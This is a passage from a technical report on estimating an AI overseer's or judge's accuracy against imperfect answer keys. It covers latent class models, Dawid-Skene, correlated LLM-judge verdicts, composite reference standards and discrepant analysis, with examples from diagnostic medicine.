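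For rare flaws, this kind of sampling avoids the instability of Staquet's formula. In the set with 100 flawed outputs, the overseer or the key flags about 169. Experts who checked all of these would find 98 of the flaws, including the 80 that the overseer caught. The only unknown would be how many flaws both missed among the other 831 outputs. If the experts checked 100 of those and found no flaws, the 831 could still contain about 25, so the overseer's sensitivity would be between 0.65 and 0.82. Checking 300 and finding none would raise the lower figure to 0.75.

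Adjudicators make mistakes too. Chew and Williams define the truth as the label that the adjudication procedure would assign, so a corrected score measures agreement with that procedure. Adjudicators trained like the people who wrote the key may overlook some of the same errors. If they miss a fifth of the key's errors, a key that is wrong on 10% of questions appears wrong on 8%, and the simple formula scores the 84%-accurate overseer at 82.4%.

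## Estimating accuracy without trusting any rater: latent class models

Better experts can correct a key, but their corrections may contain mistakes too. Latent class models don't require any rater to be trusted in advance. They treat the truth as unobserved ("latent") and the key as one more fallible rater alongside the overseer, then estimate all the raters' error rates together from the pattern of agreement. To do this, they require an assumption about how the raters' errors are related, usually that they are conditionally independent given the true answer.

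### The likelihood and the number of unknowns

Suppose three raters judge the same answers: the key, the overseer and a second panel of experts. A share *p* of the answers is truly flawed, and each rater has a sensitivity Se and a specificity Sp. If errors are conditionally independent, the chance that raters 1 and 2 flag an answer and rater 3 passes it is

*p* × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃.

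The first product covers flawed answers and the second covers sound ones. Each of the eight possible patterns of verdicts has a similar formula. Multiplying the probability of each answer's observed pattern across all answers gives the likelihood. The estimates are the values of *p*, Se and Sp that maximize it.

*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) gives the formula for any number of tests and states that all the tests must target the same condition. An oversight experiment can easily break this rule. For example, the judges in the 2023 debate study had to find the answer the question's writer had marked, but a new panel might be asked which answer is correct.

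With *J* raters, the model has 2*J* + 1 unknowns. The data give 2ᴶ pattern frequencies, but these add up to one, so only 2ᴶ − 1 are independent.

| Raters | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Two raters are therefore not enough. Even in the simplest case, where half the answers are flawed and each rater errs equally often on flawed and sound ones, a key and an overseer who agree on 74% of answers could be 90% and 80% accurate, or 100% and 74%, or both about 85%. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* (2025) reports that when researchers fit such a model to only two tests for wound infections, the estimates changed with the software's starting values.

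Three raters provide just enough information to estimate the model's parameters, apart from one ambiguity. Swapping the labels "flawed" and "sound" throughout gives a second solution with the same likelihood, in which every rater is worse than chance. Researchers normally discard this second solution.

### Three raters whose errors are independent

Researchers can solve the balanced case with symmetric errors by hand, using the earlier relation between two raters' accuracies and their agreement rate, (2*q*₁ − 1)(2*q*₂ − 1) = 2*A* − 1. Suppose the key and the overseer agree on 0.74 of the items, the key and the panel on 0.82, and the overseer and the panel on 0.74. The three products are 0.48, 0.64 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve the key and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only the key's accuracy:

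(2*q* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.64 / 0.48 = 0.64, so *q* = 0.90.

The same step gives 0.80 for the overseer and 0.90 for the panel.

In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) derived the solution for three raters with any sensitivities and specificities, and for any share of flawed items. It uses covariances between the raters' verdicts in place of the products, so a rater's estimated accuracy is high if its verdicts covary strongly with those of the other two, relative to how strongly those two covary with each other. The estimated share of flawed items depends only on how the association among all three raters compares with the associations between pairs. Pepe and Janes say they have no intuitive explanation for this.

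The method uses data efficiently. With 1,000 questions in the balanced example, the 95% interval for the overseer's accuracy extends about 2.9 points either side of the estimate, compared with 2.5 points for an overseer scored against a perfect key.

### The Dawid-Skene loop

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the standard way to fit the model in 1979. Their procedure alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the raters:

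1. Make a first guess at the truth, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct and calculate *p* and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each item is flawed, given the verdicts on it.
4. Recalculate the rates with these probabilities as weights, so that an item with a 0.8 chance of being flawed counts as 0.8 of a flawed item and 0.2 of a sound one.
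5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

In the balanced example, 1,000 questions would typically produce 650 unanimous verdicts. The overseer would dissent alone on 170 questions, and the key and the panel on 90 each. Scored against the majority, the key and the panel are each right on 910 questions and the overseer on 830. All three scores are too high, because the majority is sometimes wrong and the raters who agreed with it are still marked right.

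Step 3 corrects for this. At those accuracies, the majority is right with probability 0.95 when the overseer dissents alone, but only 0.83 when the key does. The overseer is then expected to be right on about 649 of the 650 unanimous questions, 8 of the 170 on which it dissented alone, and 149 of the remaining 180. That is 806 of 1,000, so its estimated accuracy falls from 0.83 to 0.806. The next round lowers the estimate to 0.801, and it settles at the true value of 0.80.

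### Two raters in two populations

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough if they judge two sets of items. Each set supplies three independent frequencies, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the share of flawed items in each set. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* lists the assumptions. Each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, the tests must be conditionally independent, and the disease must be more common in one population than in the other. Otherwise, the second population only repeats the information in the first.

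Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair applied a latent class model to 411 American trials for burglary or car theft in which both the judge and the jury had reported a verdict. The model treated the two crimes as two populations and estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges 1%. It also estimated that judges never convicted the innocent, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so that estimate is almost uninformative. Spencer also doubts that error rates are constant across cases, since some have much stronger evidence than others.

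An oversight researcher could use answers from a weak model and a strong one as the two populations and do without the second panel. But the assumption that error rates are equal across the two populations would be hard to defend, because a strong model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. In Fiedler's experiment, the judge's error rates differed sharply between the two models it marked.

### Two raters who share errors

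The estimates can be badly wrong if two of the three raters make the same mistakes, for instance because they learned from the same source. In every row of this table, the true accuracies are 0.90 for the key, 0.80 for the overseer and 0.90 for the panel.

| Errors | Agreement: key-overseer, key-panel, overseer-panel | Estimate for key | Estimate for overseer | Estimate for panel |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
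| Independent | 0.74, 0.82, 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Key and panel share errors | 0.74, 0.90, 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Key and overseer share errors | 0.84, 0.82, 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

In the second row, the key and the panel are both wrong on 5% of the questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The model counts their extra agreement as accuracy, so its accuracy estimates rise for both of them and fall for the overseer. Its estimate for the overseer is still closer to the truth than the 0.74 that plain scoring would give.

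In the third row, the key and the overseer are both wrong on 7% of the questions instead of 2%. Plain scoring overrates the overseer at 0.84. The latent class model overrates it even more and ranks it above the panel, whose true accuracy is ten points higher. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the overseer runs from about 0.83 to 0.88 and excludes the true value.

The researcher could not tell from the data that anything was wrong, because the model has as many unknowns as there are agreement rates and so reproduces the frequency of every pattern exactly in all three rows. Pepe and Janes point out that, in general, data from three tests cannot show whether the independence assumption holds.

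### What the latent class stands for

Pepe and Janes could check a latent class model against the truth because a gold standard had established whether each of 666 subjects had impaired hearing. The model used only the subjects' results on three tests for hearing impairment.

| | Sensitivity, model | Sensitivity, actual | Specificity, model | Specificity, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Test 1 | 84% | 66% | 87% | 60% |
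| Test 2 | 76% | 63% | 87% | 64% |
| Test 3 | 90% | 75% | 69% | 46% |

The tests were not much better than guessing, but they tended to be wrong about the same people, which made the model overestimate their accuracy. The model also estimated that 54% of subjects were impaired, when 42% were. The fitted model suggested diagnosing impairment when at least two tests were positive, a rule that would have misclassified 42% of the unimpaired subjects and 30% of the impaired ones.

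Spencer builds on Uebersax's 1988 result to explain why errors in this direction are common. A latent class model divides items into the two groups that best account for the raters' verdicts, but those groups may not be the flawed answers and the sound ones. Suppose that all three raters respond to how confident an answer sounds, that this cue points to the right verdict on 80% of answers, and that each rater follows the cue 95% of the time. The model will estimate each rater's accuracy at 0.95, which is how often they follow the cue. Their accuracy in judging the answers is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

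A survey of University of Maryland graduates, which Spencer also discusses, shows the same effect. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 people three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a D or an F, and compared the answers with the registrar's records. The model estimated that the question about the worst grade ever received missed 1% of those with a D or an F, but the records showed that it missed 25%. Someone who hides or has forgotten a bad grade will probably leave it out of all three answers, so the model's two groups were closer to those who reported a bad grade and those who didn't than to those who had received one and those who hadn't.

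Uebersax's result guarantees that the model never overstates a rater's error rates, but only under two conditions. Every rater must identify the latent class at least as well as chance, and once the class is known, also knowing the truth must not help predict the verdicts. The second condition fails when only the key and the panel share errors, which is why the overseer's estimated accuracy in the earlier example was too low.

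### Adding dependence to the model

Researchers who suspect shared errors can include them in the model, for example by adding a covariance term for a pair of raters. The chance that both flag a flawed answer becomes Se₁ × Se₂ + *c*, where *c* is zero if their errors are independent. When the key and the panel shared errors in the example above, *c* was 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.04.

Each such term adds an unknown, and three raters don't provide enough data to estimate any of them. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe the result as negative degrees of freedom, meaning that the data no longer determine a unique answer. With four raters, some of these terms can be included. The paratuberculosis study used four tests on sheep and goats and allowed for dependence between two antibody tests, which measure the same biological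 process, and between a DNA test and a culture of the bacteria. With separate terms for infected and healthy animals, the model has 13 unknowns, and the data provide 15 independent frequencies.

Another way is to give each item a hidden trait, such as difficulty, that affects several raters at once. Statisticians call this a random effect. The chance that rater *j* flags a flawed item might be

Φ(*a*ⱼ + σ*u*),

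where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *a*ⱼ reflects the rater's skill, *u* varies from item to item, and σ controls how strongly the trait matters. If σ is zero, the raters are conditionally independent. A single σ can cover a whole group of raters, so this approach adds few unknowns.

### A medical case with five tests

*Different latent class models were used and evaluated* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) used random effects to evaluate tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. The usual reference standard is a culture grown from a stool sample. The bacteria are fragile and can die on contact with air, so a culture misses some infections. A newer test that detects one of these missed infections is marked wrong.

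The researchers had results from five tests on 623 patients: the culture, a DNA test and three immunological tests that look for campylobacter proteins. They compared three models, one with independent errors, one with a random effect common to all five tests, and one with a random effect only for the immunological tests, which might give wrong results for the same reasons. Model fitting can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so they fitted each model from 100 different sets of starting values.

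All five tests were positive for 41 patients. The model with independent errors predicted 34, and formal tests of fit rejected both it and the model with a common effect. The model with an effect for the immunological tests predicted 40 and narrowly passed, but two pairs of tests were still more dependent than it allowed for.

That model estimated the culture's sensitivity at 82% (95% interval: 70% to 90%) and the share of infected patients at 10.5%, compared with 9.0% by culture. Two of the immunological tests had sensitivities and specificities above 97%, and both would have looked worse if scored against the culture.

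The conclusion about the culture is credible partly because biologists already had reason to expect it to miss infections. The statistical evidence alone is weaker than the sample of 623 patients suggests. All five tests were negative for 522 of them, so the estimated sensitivities depend on about 65 infected people.

### Models that fit equally well and disagree

The campylobacter researchers could reject two of their three models, but often the data don't rule out any. Suppose the key and the panel agree on 90% of the questions, and the overseer agrees with each of them on 74%. If the key and the panel are equally accurate and the overseer errs independently of them, the values in each row below would produce those agreement rates.

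| Share of the key's errors that the panel repeats | Accuracy of key and panel | Accuracy of overseer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 67% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

All four rows predict the same frequency for each pattern of verdicts, so no amount of data from these three raters could distinguish them. The key is far better than the overseer in the top row and far worse in the bottom row.

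Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the problem extends to models with dependence terms. Choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates, and with few tests, measures of fit may not reveal which form is right. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also cite studies in which models with different forms of dependence fitted well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. More raters help only slowly. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports simulations in which two common forms of dependence were very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

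The published version of Pepe and Janes's *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. For an oversight experiment, that means finding out what sources the people who wrote the key used, whether the panel saw the key, and which models each rater consulted.

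Checking some items against a true gold standard, where one exists, also helps. Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that checking even a small percentage of items made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence, according to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health.

### Asking one model judge ten times

Asking the same language model for its verdict many times seems an easy way to get extra raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested whether such verdicts are independent. Seven open-weight models judged whether each of 250 responses matched a reference answer, ten times under each of three prompts. The paper compared the 52,500 verdicts with human labels.

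If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, *N* verdicts carry as much information as

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. On the 150 responses that were evenly split between right and wrong, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Asking more often would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

A latent class model that ignores this correlation treats consistency as evidence of accuracy. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of items and gives the same verdict all ten times on every item. The model handles these verdicts as if they came from ten independent raters who always agree, so it estimates their error rate as zero. In the experiment, a model of this kind underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for how often the judge accepted wrong responses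 never contained the rate calculated from the human labels.

Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability of being accepted, drawn from a beta distribution. This adds one unknown, the correlation ρ, and generally requires at least five verdicts per item. On the evenly split responses, the model's intervals contained the human-label rate in 90% of cases, but they were 0.53 wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This width correctly reflected how little information the verdicts contained. In simulations with ρ at 0.90, even the beta-binomial model estimated the judge's total error rate at about 0.06 when it was actually 0.25.

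### Panels of different judges

Using several models as judges gives more information, but their mistakes may still overlap. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) represents this overlap with an Ising model, which originally described interacting magnets in physics. Each pair of judges has a coupling, which is positive if they tend to vote "yes" together and negative if they tend not to. The couplings can depend on whether an item's true label is "yes" or "no".

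They give an example in which judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike. On one item, judge 1 votes "no" and the other two vote "yes". A method that assumes independence gives "yes" a probability of 97%, even when it has each judge's exact error rates. The correct probability is 4%, because that combination of votes almost never occurs when the true label is "yes". The example is extreme, however, since the combination would occur on only about one item in 400. Over all items, the independence method would be right 84% of the time, compared with 86% for the best possible method.

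The differences on real data were larger. With six language models as judges, the coupled model matched the datasets' labels on 90% of items in a test of relevance, 79% in a test of toxicity and 68% in a test of summaries. A weighted vote that assumes independence scored 82%, 72% and 61%. These results show how well the method recovers labels, but not whether it correctly estimates each judge's accuracy, which an oversight experiment would need. With six judges, the full model has 43 unknowns and 63 independent frequencies to estimate them from. With three raters, it would have 13 unknowns and only 7 frequencies, which is too few to determine them all.

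*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) examines another assumption, that every item belongs to one of a few distinct classes. Dawid-Skene has one class for each point on the rating scale. If quality actually varies continuously, the fitted model converges to a wrong description as the number of items grows. Ahn proves that its scores can then stay less accurate than the best possible scores, however many items the judges rate. Accuracy is measured by the squared correlation between the scores and true quality.

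The theorem doesn't give the size of the shortfall, which seems to have been small in Ahn's experiments. AGORA, a method that treats quality as continuous, correlated with human ratings at 0.568 on news summaries, 0.729 on dialogue and 0.439 on translations, compared with 0.561, 0.717 and 0.438 for Dawid-Skene. AGORA also assumes that judges err independently once an item's quality is fixed, and Ahn warns that it inherits any bias all the judges share.

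Researchers who only want to rank models can make weaker assumptions. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single judge of unknown accuracy can rank models correctly, given enough items, if it marks each answer right or wrong, does better than chance, and has the same error rates for every model. With three or more possible scores, the true ranking may be impossible to recover even if the other conditions hold. Equal error rates are a demanding condition even for right-or-wrong marking. In Fiedler's biology experiment, the judge's error rates differed between models, and the worse model ranked higher.

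## Combining experts and re-checking disputed items

A latent class model keeps the experts' verdicts separate and estimates how far to trust each expert. A simpler method is to merge the verdicts into one key. When the merging follows a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, medical statisticians call the result a composite reference standard. The QuALITY key is an example, because it takes the majority answer of several readers. Another common repair is to keep the original key and have experts re-check only the items where the overseer disagrees with it. Both merging and re-checking can remove many of a key's errors and still leave the overseer's score further from the truth.

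### Rules for combining experts

If two experts err independently, each with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the key's accuracy depends on how their judgments are combined. When an output counts as flawed if either expert flags it, the key's sensitivity rises to 1 − 0.10², or 0.99, because a flaw is left out only if both experts miss it. Its specificity falls to 0.97², or 0.94, because a sound output counts as sound only if both experts pass it. Counting an output as flawed only if both experts flag it has the opposite effect, with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.999. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls these rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

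| Rule for the key | Flaws missed | Sound outputs mislabelled | Total errors | Perfect overseer's measured sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One expert | 10 | 27 | 37 | 77% |
| Flawed if either of two says so | 1 | 53 | 54 | 65% |
| Flawed if both of two say so | 19 | 1 | 20 | 99% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 2 | 5 | 98% |

The "either" rule does worse than a single expert here because sound outputs outnumber flawed ones nine to one, and each extra expert is another chance to mislabel a sound one. The rule makes 79 errors with three experts and 127 with five. The best rule for two experts depends on how common flaws are. For experts like these, "either" makes fewer errors than "both" when more than about 24% of outputs are flawed. If half were flawed, "either" would make about 35 errors and "both" about 95.

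Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derived the general formulas for the "either" rule. Their example was chlamydia, which has no gold-standard test. They showed that adding tests raises the composite's sensitivity but lowers its specificity, unless every test has perfect specificity. Dendukuri and colleagues (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, point out that estimates based on a composite also vary with the disease's prevalence, so they may not be comparable across studies. One of their examples is a South African study that classified a child as having tuberculosis if any of four tests was positive. Both papers recommend statistical models over composites. Their criticism applies mainly to the "either" rule. The majority rule in the table does far better,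 provided that the experts err independently.

Even a composite of established tests can be less accurate than the test it is used to evaluate. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers compared a urine test for a type of pneumonia with a composite of blood, sputum and other cultures. A latent class analysis of 27 studies suggested that the urine test was more sensitive than the composite.

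### Shared expert errors

Experts with similar training are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose half of each expert's errors are on outputs that every expert misjudges, and the other half are independent.

| Rule for the key | Errors, all independent | Errors, half shared | Errors, all shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One expert | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Either of two | 54 | 46 | 37 |
| Both of two | 20 | 28 | 37 |
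| Majority of three | 5 | 20 | 37 |

If the experts share half of their errors, the majority key has four times as many errors as before. If they share all of them, three experts are no better than one. The "either" rule improves, because experts who mislabel the same sound outputs add fewer false labels in total. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that positive correlation between two tests' errors lowers the sensitivity of the "either" rule and raises its specificity, and has the opposite effects on the "both" rule.

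Voting also changes which errors remain. In the half-shared case, every expert makes more than nine in ten of the majority key's errors, and an overseer with a similar education may well make them too. Suppose the overseer repeats 80% of the errors that every expert makes and 10% of the others. Against one expert's key, *s* is 0.45 and the overseer's score is 0.4 points too low. Against the majority's key, *s* is 0.75 and the score is 1 point too high. The majority key therefore gives a less accurate score, even though it has about half as many errors. Schiller and colleagues warn that a composite can overestimate a new test's accuracy when the two share errors.

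*Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) examined a composite that test makers had used, which classified a person as infected if at least two of four combinations of test and specimen were positive. In a series of simulated scenarios, none of the 95% intervals for a new test's sensitivity contained the true value. A two-of-four rule would leave only about five errors if it combined the independent experts above. The composite may have done so badly partly because combinations that use the same specimen or a similar test can easily share errors.

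### A vote or a discussion

A composite standard applies one rule to every item. In what Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call a panel or consensus diagnosis, experts decide each case themselves, for example by discussing it, as the radiologists in the knee X-ray study did. Anyone can recompute the result of a vote from the individual verdicts, and can calculate the vote's error rate from the error rates of those verdicts. If a panel records only its conclusions, readers can't do either.

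A discussion can correct mistakes that a vote can't. Three independent experts like those above would split on about 106 of the 1,000 outputs. The majority would be right on about 100 of these and the lone dissenter on about 5. Those 5 are nearly all of the majority's errors, so almost none would remain if the experts who were right always persuaded the others. But if mistaken dissenters persuaded the majority in more than 5 of the other 100 cases, the panel would do worse than a simple vote. Researchers can find out whether discussion helped or hurt if the experts record their own verdicts before they meet and someone with better evidence later checks a sample of the changes.

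### Re-checking only the disagreements

Having several experts judge every item is expensive. A cheaper method is to have someone settle only the items on which the overseer and the key disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of 1,000 two-option questions, the overseer's true accuracy is 80%, and their errors are independent. The overseer and the key agree on 740 questions, including 20 on which both are wrong. They disagree on the other 260, and the overseer is right on 80 of those. A perfect re-check of the 260 raises the overseer's score from 74% to 82%, two percentage points above their true accuracy. The excess comes from the 20 questions on which both were wrong, which still count as correct because only disagreements were re-checked.

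If the overseer repeats 60% of the key's errors, the score starts at 82% and the re-check raises it to 86%. In general, perfect re-checking of the disagreements adds *e*(1 − *s*) to the measured score and gives

re-checked score = *a* + *es*.

This equals the lenient score described earlier, and it is never too low. It is closer to the truth than the original score only if *s* is below one third.

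Re-checking doesn't reliably fix rankings either. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, protocol B led the more accurate protocol A by 88% to 82%. After a perfect re-check of each protocol's disagreements, B would still lead by 92% to 91%.

A numerical example in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows how many errors re-checking only the disputed items can hide. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A perfect third test is used on the other nine and agrees with the new test on eight of them, so the new test's apparent agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. Its true accuracy is 212 of 220, or 96.4%. Under the revised figures, the new test appears to miss 1 of 46 people with the condition, when it really misses 7 of 51. The older test also missed six of those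 seven, so they were never re-checked.

The score can only rise, because items can move from disagreement to agreement but not the other way. FDA notes that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In the example with 260 disagreements, coin flips would agree with the overseer on about 130 and raise the score to 87%, more than a perfect re-check would. A second expert who is as accurate as the key and errs independently would raise it to 83%. If the same expert re-checked all 1,000 questions and those answers became the key, the overseer would score 74% again.

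### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Discrepant analysis became controversial in the 1990s, when laboratories were evaluating DNA tests for chlamydia. The reference standard was growing the bacteria in culture, which misses some infections. A DNA test that found one of these was marked wrong, so researchers re-tested people with a positive DNA test and a negative culture, and reclassified them as infected if the re-test confirmed it. Hadgu (1996) argued in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* that this inflates the DNA test's sensitivity and specificity even if the re-test is perfect, and that nobody should use it to evaluate a test.

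In reply, Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, compared this bias with the bias from using culture alone. They found that the re-tested estimate of specificity had only a small bias, generally smaller than that of the culture-based estimate. For sensitivity, the result depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives.

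For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected, culture detects 70% of infections, and the DNA test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Assume the two tests' errors are independent, and that only people with a positive DNA test and a negative culture are re-tested, with a perfect test.

| Culture's specificity | DNA test's measure | True value | Against culture | After re-testing |
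|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| 100% | Specificity | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| 99% | Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| 99% | Specificity | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Re-testing corrects the specificity estimate whether culture never gives a false positive or gives one in 1% of uninfected people. In the first case it makes a correct sensitivity estimate wrong, but in the second it improves a poor one. Re-testing only one kind of disagreement can therefore leave the sensitivity estimate too low or too high.

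Hadgu was right that discrepant resolution is biased, but Green and colleagues were also right that the alternative was often worse. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) likewise concluded in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that either estimate can be closer to the truth. The FDA sided with the critics in 2007, calling discrepant resolution "a more complicated wrong solution". *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) still cites it as an example of how studies introduce bias.

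### A cheap search for key errors

Disagreements are a good place to look for errors in a key. Re-checking the 260 disputed questions in the example above finds 80 of the key's 100 errors, whereas 260 questions chosen at random would contain about 26. This kind of search helped the physicists who found errors in their own solutions after GPT-6 Astra contradicted them. It probably inflated Astra's score very little, because Astra's wrong answers to such problems would rarely match the physicists' wrong solutions.

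Re-checking disputed items does no harm if researchers keep the results out of the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023), a study of a test for infected joints, used additional tests to investigate disagreements and published the findings, but calculated the panel's performance from the original results.

Without a re-check, it is hard to tell from the pattern of disagreements who is right. *Contrast-enhanced ultrasound versus CT angiography for endoleak detection after EVAR* (2026), a review of scans for leaks around repaired arteries, reports 116 pairs of scans in which ultrasound showed a leak that the CT-based reference did not, and 67 in which the reverse happened. By convention the 116 count as ultrasound's false alarms, but CT may have missed some real leaks. The review recommends adjudicating or following up such disagreements without assuming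 that either scan is wrong.

Re-checking disagreements does give an unbiased measure of the difference between two protocols' true accuracies. If both protocols judge the same items, that difference depends only on the items where their verdicts differ, so a perfect re-check of those items gives it exactly for the full set, without using the original key. In the FDA example, the new test was right on eight of the nine disputed people and the older test on one, so the new test correctly classified seven more people overall. FDA's statement that re-checking can't show how much better one test is than the other is true of sensitivity, which depends on how many people have the condition, but not of overall accuracy on the people tested.

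### Re-checking some agreements too

To estimate accuracy, researchers also have to re-check a weighted random sample of the agreements. In the example, they might re-check all 260 disagreements and one in five of the 740 agreements, or 148. They would expect to find 80 key errors among the disagreements and 4 among the sampled agreements. Each of those 4 represents 5 errors in the full set of agreements, so the estimated accuracy is 0.74 + 0.08 − 0.02, or 0.80. This estimate is uncertain by about 1.7 percentage points either way, because the number of errors found in the sample varies by chance.

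Hawkins and colleagues derived the corresponding estimates and standard errors for sensitivity and specificity. In their invented example, a new test and an imperfect reference classify 3,000 specimens. Both tests are positive for 1,800 specimens, only the new test for 600, only the reference for 200, and neither for 400. A perfect test then re-checks 200 specimens from each group.

| Method | New test's sensitivity |
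|---|---:|
| Scored against the imperfect reference | 90.0% |
| Disagreements re-checked, agreements trusted | 98.6% |
| All four groups sampled and weighted | 95.6% |

Hawkins and colleagues give the last figure a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.4 points. They calculated that checking the new test directly against the perfect one would have taken 1,450 specimens to reach the same precision, compared with 800 here.

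FDA says an unbiased estimate requires a re-check that uses a reference standard and covers at least some of the agreements. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues are more cautious and call for more research on whether sampling agreements removes enough of the bias. If the sample is random and the re-check never errs, the weighted estimate has no bias of this kind beyond small-sample effects. Their doubt is reasonable when the re-check is another imperfect test, because weighting corrects for which items the experts saw but not for their mistakes.

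### When the overseer's answers shape the new key

Incorporation bias arises when the verdicts being evaluated help form the standard they are scored against. Discrepant analysis, which re-checks only the disagreements between the overseer and the original key, inherently has this problem. On a two-option question, it produces the same key as a majority vote in which the overseer, the original key and the re-checker each have one vote. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compared two tests for respiratory viruses this way. The study ran a third test only on available specimens where the two disagreed, then scored each of the two against a two-out-of-three vote that included its own result.

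The bias also affects comparisons with other overseers. Suppose researchers repair a key by re-checking the 260 questions that one overseer disputed. That overseer shares all 20 errors left in the key. A second overseer is also 80% accurate but makes independent errors. Both would score 74% on the original key, but on the repaired key the first would score 82% and the second 78.8%.

Scoring a test against an answer key that includes its own results can guarantee part of the score. *When Diagnosis Meets Reality* (2026), a study of malaria tests, counted a person as infected if either of two tests was positive, then scored one of those tests against this composite. Under that rule, the test can't be positive when the composite is negative, so its specificity must be 100%, however poor the test is. The study reports 75%, so either the figure or the description of the rule must be wrong.

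The overlap can be harder to see when the test became part of the standard earlier. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (2016) examined a protein test for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The test is already one of the criteria for the diagnosis, so re-evaluating it against diagnosed cases partly compares it with itself. An autopsy would avoid this but is available for only a small fraction of patients.

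In an oversight experiment, the assistant can have the same effect as the overseer. Suppose an overseer relies on an assistant and repeats 60 of the key's 100 errors, and the experts who re-check the items consult the same assistant. If the experts find all 40 errors where the overseer disagreed with the key, but only 20 of the 60 where the overseer agreed with it, the overseer's estimated accuracy will be 84% instead of 80%, even if the experts re-check every item.

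Even if the overseer and its assistant have no vote in the new key, experts who see their answers may still be swayed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) calls this diagnostic review bias. A radiologist who knows that the new test was positive may search the reference scan more carefully for disease. In the example with 260 disagreements, the overseer is wrong on 180. If seeing its answers led the experts to accept a fifth of those errors, the re-checked score would rise from 82% to 85.6%.

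Researchers can prevent much of this by hiding who gave which answer and presenting the options in random order. They should also mix agreements in with the disagreements, unlabeled, because an expert who receives only disputed items knows that the key is in doubt. The FDA recommends constructing any new standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting the first specimen. An oversight experiment can follow this advice by having experts re-check a random sample of the key before any overseer sees the questions, though it then loses the advantage of focusing on disagreements.

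Blinded experts can miss subtle errors. An expert may notice a slip in a long derivation only after reading the argument against it, and that argument often comes from the overseer or the assistant. Researchers can ask for a blind verdict first, then show the expert the best case for each answer and record any change. Readers can then see how much of the overseer's score depends on arguments that the overseer's side supplied.

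## Scoring against probabilities instead of single answers

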